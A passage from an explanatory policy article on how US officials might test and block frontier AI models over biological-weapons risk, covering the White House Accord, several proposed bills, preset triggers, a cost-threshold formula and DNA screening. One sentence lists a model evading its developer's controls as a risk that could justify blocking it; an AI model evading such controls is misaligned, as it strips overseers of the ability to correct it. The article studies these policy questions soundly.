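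According to SecureBio, officials raised their concerns through informal channels, and the department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, which prompted the worldwide shutdown. The department can still reimpose the restriction.

SecureBio calls this improvisation and argues that it would be far more dangerous in biology, where the risk is harder to measure. Officials can test a claimed software flaw on a computer, but they could not check in 90 minutes whether a model would help a novice in a laboratory. A rule based on nationality would also poorly suit biological risk, because it would cut off foreign vaccine researchers while leaving a dangerous American with full access.

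The tests under the June order might not prevent a repeat. The Brennan Center points out that nobody has explained what happens if officials have not finished testing after 30 days, or if they and the developer disagree about a fix. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, but President Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is meant to make companies' own controls more systematic. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, although Hiscott and Hendrycks list xAI instead of SpaceX. Microsoft, which lets the US centre test its models, did not sign.

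The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Panjabi (2026) writes in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that biosecurity is among the risks the Accord asks companies to control, but that companies still largely decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

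The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines that the companies had agreed with its AI task force, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. By 31 December 2026 each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.

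By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. An auditor could still help with biological risk by checking that a company ran the tests it promised and responded as its own policy requires. But if the policy sets a weak standard, a company could pass the audit and release a dangerous model. The announced commitments do not include a biological test result that would require any company to delay a release.

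### What Congress might let the government block

Several proposals would give the government a clearer power to stop a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. A fourth bill would give the Department of Homeland Security an emergency power (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, which *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) summarises.

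| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could block, and on what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Release of any advanced model that has not received approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
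| "Kill switch" bill | Not mainly a testing bill | Continued operation of a system judged capable of "catastrophic harm", in certain emergencies |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Release or use of a model, if a judge agrees that it poses an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |

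The proposals differ most in who bears the risk when a result is unclear. Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market until it is approved, so an unclear biology result could delay its release. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available unless the government can persuade a judge. The "imminent" standard would be hard to meet with a biological evaluation, which can show that a model gives dangerous advice but not that anyone is about to use it. Officials might also need intelligence about a particular plot.

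Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A model that helped someone plan a conventional bombing would apparently not qualify, even if the bombing could kill more than 50 people. Developers could pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, though an evaluator might still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

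Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills they compare. It is the only one with formal support from both parties, and it would let officials issue emergency orders almost immediately. But most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force, long enough for several generations of models to appear.

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have discussed a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. Cruz wrote that the talks concerned biological and nuclear threats. The talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).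 Any of these bills not passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Officials with a blocking power must still decide when to use it. Raj Panjabi proposes that they choose the warning signs beforehand and pair each with an action. The idea comes from Panjabi's time at the White House. In 2023 a flu virus infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of a real emergency. Local hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases, so Panjabi advised waiting.

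For AI and biology, Panjabi suggests three triggers.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders a worrying AI-generated DNA sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Biological design systems carry watermarks and tracing tools |
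| Proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | DNA suppliers, remotely operated laboratories and makers of desktop DNA machines face wider screening |

Panjabi is looking for signs, other than scores on question tests, that AI is helping people get from knowledge to physical work. The existing evidence is weakest on this point.

Governments would need to begin at least two of the three actions before anything had gone wrong, so the actions are less like emergency responses than the flu example suggests. Officials would struggle to recognise an AI-generated sequence unless watermarking and tracing were already in place, and independent testing is one of the ways they might discover the first trigger. The third trigger could also come late, because convincing proof would probably require a long laboratory trial or a criminal investigation.

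Someone also has to declare that a trigger has been met. SecureBio leaves that question to policymakers and concentrates on giving them reliable evidence. It makes three recommendations:

- The government should require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses, and protect developers from some lawsuits if they submit models for testing and fix the problems.
- Testers should standardise their biological tests, so that a score means the same thing for different models and at different times.
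- Developers should not give advanced biological capabilities to unverified users by default, and a national standard should replace each company's own rules on access.

The first recommendation depends on companies wanting government business. It would have little effect on a foreign developer of open-weight models that sells nothing to the US government.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends legal duties as well as incentives. Once a model crossed thresholds for computing power and biological capability, its developer would have to test it before release, keep the results, monitor its use and test it again after major updates. A federal body, preferably CAISI, would define the thresholds and could fine companies that did not comply. The rules would also cover biological AI tools that use too little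 computing power to count as frontier models.

Another Belfer Center paper proposes a market of licensed private auditors, with the government setting the safety outcomes they enforce. That could provide more testers than a small agency can hire, but the government would still need enough experts of its own to notice a bad audit.

### The case against fixed triggers

A test score can be an unreliable trigger for restrictions. Suppose a government restricts any model that scores at least 60% on a test with 280 questions, the size of AISI's biology set. Because the score depends partly on which questions are chosen, a model that would get 57% of all such questions right has about a 16% chance of being restricted, and one that would get 63% right has about a 15% chance of avoiding restriction. Developers would also have a reason to adjust their models to score just under 60%.

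A trigger for government action based on laboratory trials would often miss real uplift. A government that waited for a statistically significant result from a trial the size of Active Site's would miss a doubling of novices' odds of success nearly two times out of three. If uplift rises gradually, as SecureBio expects, there is also no obvious threshold for acting.

Restrictions can also hinder medicine. Owens describes a RAND report that recommends protecting some biological tools and datasets that contribute to medical advances, and notes that limiting public access could slow science. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, suggests tiers of access so that legitimate scientists can still use the most sensitive data. Tiers would reduce the harm to research, but scientists at small or poorly funded institutions may find it harder to prove who they are and to wait for approval.

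The other main objection is that restricting one model achieves little if attackers can use another. A restriction mostly inconveniences honest users if an equally capable open-weight model is already available, but it delays attackers by several months if open-weight models are that far behind.

These objections are strongest against a single trigger that sets off a drastic action. Governments could instead require less evidence for cheap steps than for expensive ones. Let C be the cost of acting against a harmless model and L the net loss from failing to act against a dangerous one. Acting is worthwhile when the probability p that the model is dangerous satisfies

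p > C / (C + L)

Suppose L is 20 units. A short delay for more testing that does 1 unit of harm is worthwhile if p is above about 5%. Shutting the model off for everyone, which does 10 units of harm, is worthwhile only if p is above 33%. If attackers could get most of the same help elsewhere, so that acting would prevent only a fifth of the loss, L falls to 4 and the thresholds rise to 20% and 71%.

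Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and people who disagree about the danger will choose different numbers. But officials who had discussed them beforehand would at least know which steps they could justify on weak evidence. They could respond to a borderline score by ordering more tests or temporarily limiting access, and keep a full shutdown for cases where several kinds of evidence agreed.

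### Defences that work whichever model was used

Some defences, such as DNA-synthesis screening, work regardless of which model, if any, an attacker uses. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can check the customer's identity and compare the requested sequence with known dangerous ones. A government can strengthen these checks in response to a worrying model without restricting honest users' access to it.

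If AI tripled the number of dangerous people who get as far as ordering DNA, screening that stopped two-thirds of them would reduce the number who get past that step to what it would have been with neither AI nor screening. This would be true even if they had all used open-weight models that nobody could withdraw.

Model evaluations can show where these checks need to improve. SecureBio reports that models are getting better at tasks relevant to evading DNA screening. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that suppliers judge a sequence by what it does as well as by whether it matches a list. They also want compulsory screening of customers and sequences, and identity checks on buyers of desktop machines that make DNA. According to Panjabi, a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not advanced since January 2026.

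Screening covers only attacks that involve ordered or machine-made DNA. Outbreak detection is a later defence, for an agent that has already begun to spread. Public health laboratories can look for unusual genetic material in wastewater and patients' samples, including material from previously unknown organisms. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) predicts that AI will help by flagging unusual patterns across human, animal and plant health data and speeding up the design of treatments.

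Early detection can limit how many people an infectious agent harms. It cannot protect the first victims, and it helps less against toxins, which do not spread from person to person. It may also deter some attackers, since an attack that authorities contain quickly is less likely to achieve its purpose. For this reason, RAND's report counts public health preparedness as a form of deterrence.

A test result can help governments decide when to pay for such defences. If a closed model shows a worrying new ability, officials may have only months before an open-weight model matches it, while a monitoring network can take years to build. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a permanent fund for outbreak monitoring that would automatically release emergency money under preset conditions. The fund would apply Panjabi's idea to the outbreak itself, which health officials can measure more directly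 than the danger from a model.
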